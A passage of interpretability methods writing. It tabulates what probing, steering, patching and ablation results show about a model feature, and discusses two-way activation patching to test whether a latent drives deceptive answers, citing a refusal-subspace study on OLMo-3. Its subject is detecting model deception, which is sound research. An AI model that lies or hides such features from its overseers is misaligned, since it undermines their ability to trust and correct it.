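| Result | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The feature separates new deceptive and honest prompts | Difference | Whether it affects the output at all |
| The gradient predicts a change in the output | Effect, for small changes | Larger changes and other outputs |
| Steering works better than random and unrelated directions of equal length | Effect | Whether the model uses this route without steering |
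| Patching the feature from a matched prompt changes the output, by no more than patching the whole activation | Effect, at realistic values, with some support for use | An unintended pathway, or other features that do the same |
| Ablation removes the behaviour, and equally large random changes don't | Use, on the prompts tested | Other prompts, and other features the model also needs |
| Ablation changes nothing | None | Redundancy, compensation, a ceiling or an intervention made too late |

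A claim that the model uses a latent is strongest when patching works in both directions. The deception team could copy the latent's values from honest prompts into matched deceptive ones to see whether the lying stops, and from deceptive prompts into honest ones to see whether it starts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends testing both directions because a change that is enough to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

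Even then, the latent may be only one of several parts involved. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, patching the moral subspace in OLMo-3 had a specific effect on refusal, since patching a random subspace of the same size changed refusal by only 0.0005. But patching everything except the moral subspace changed refusal by 0.064, more than twice as much as patching the moral subspace.
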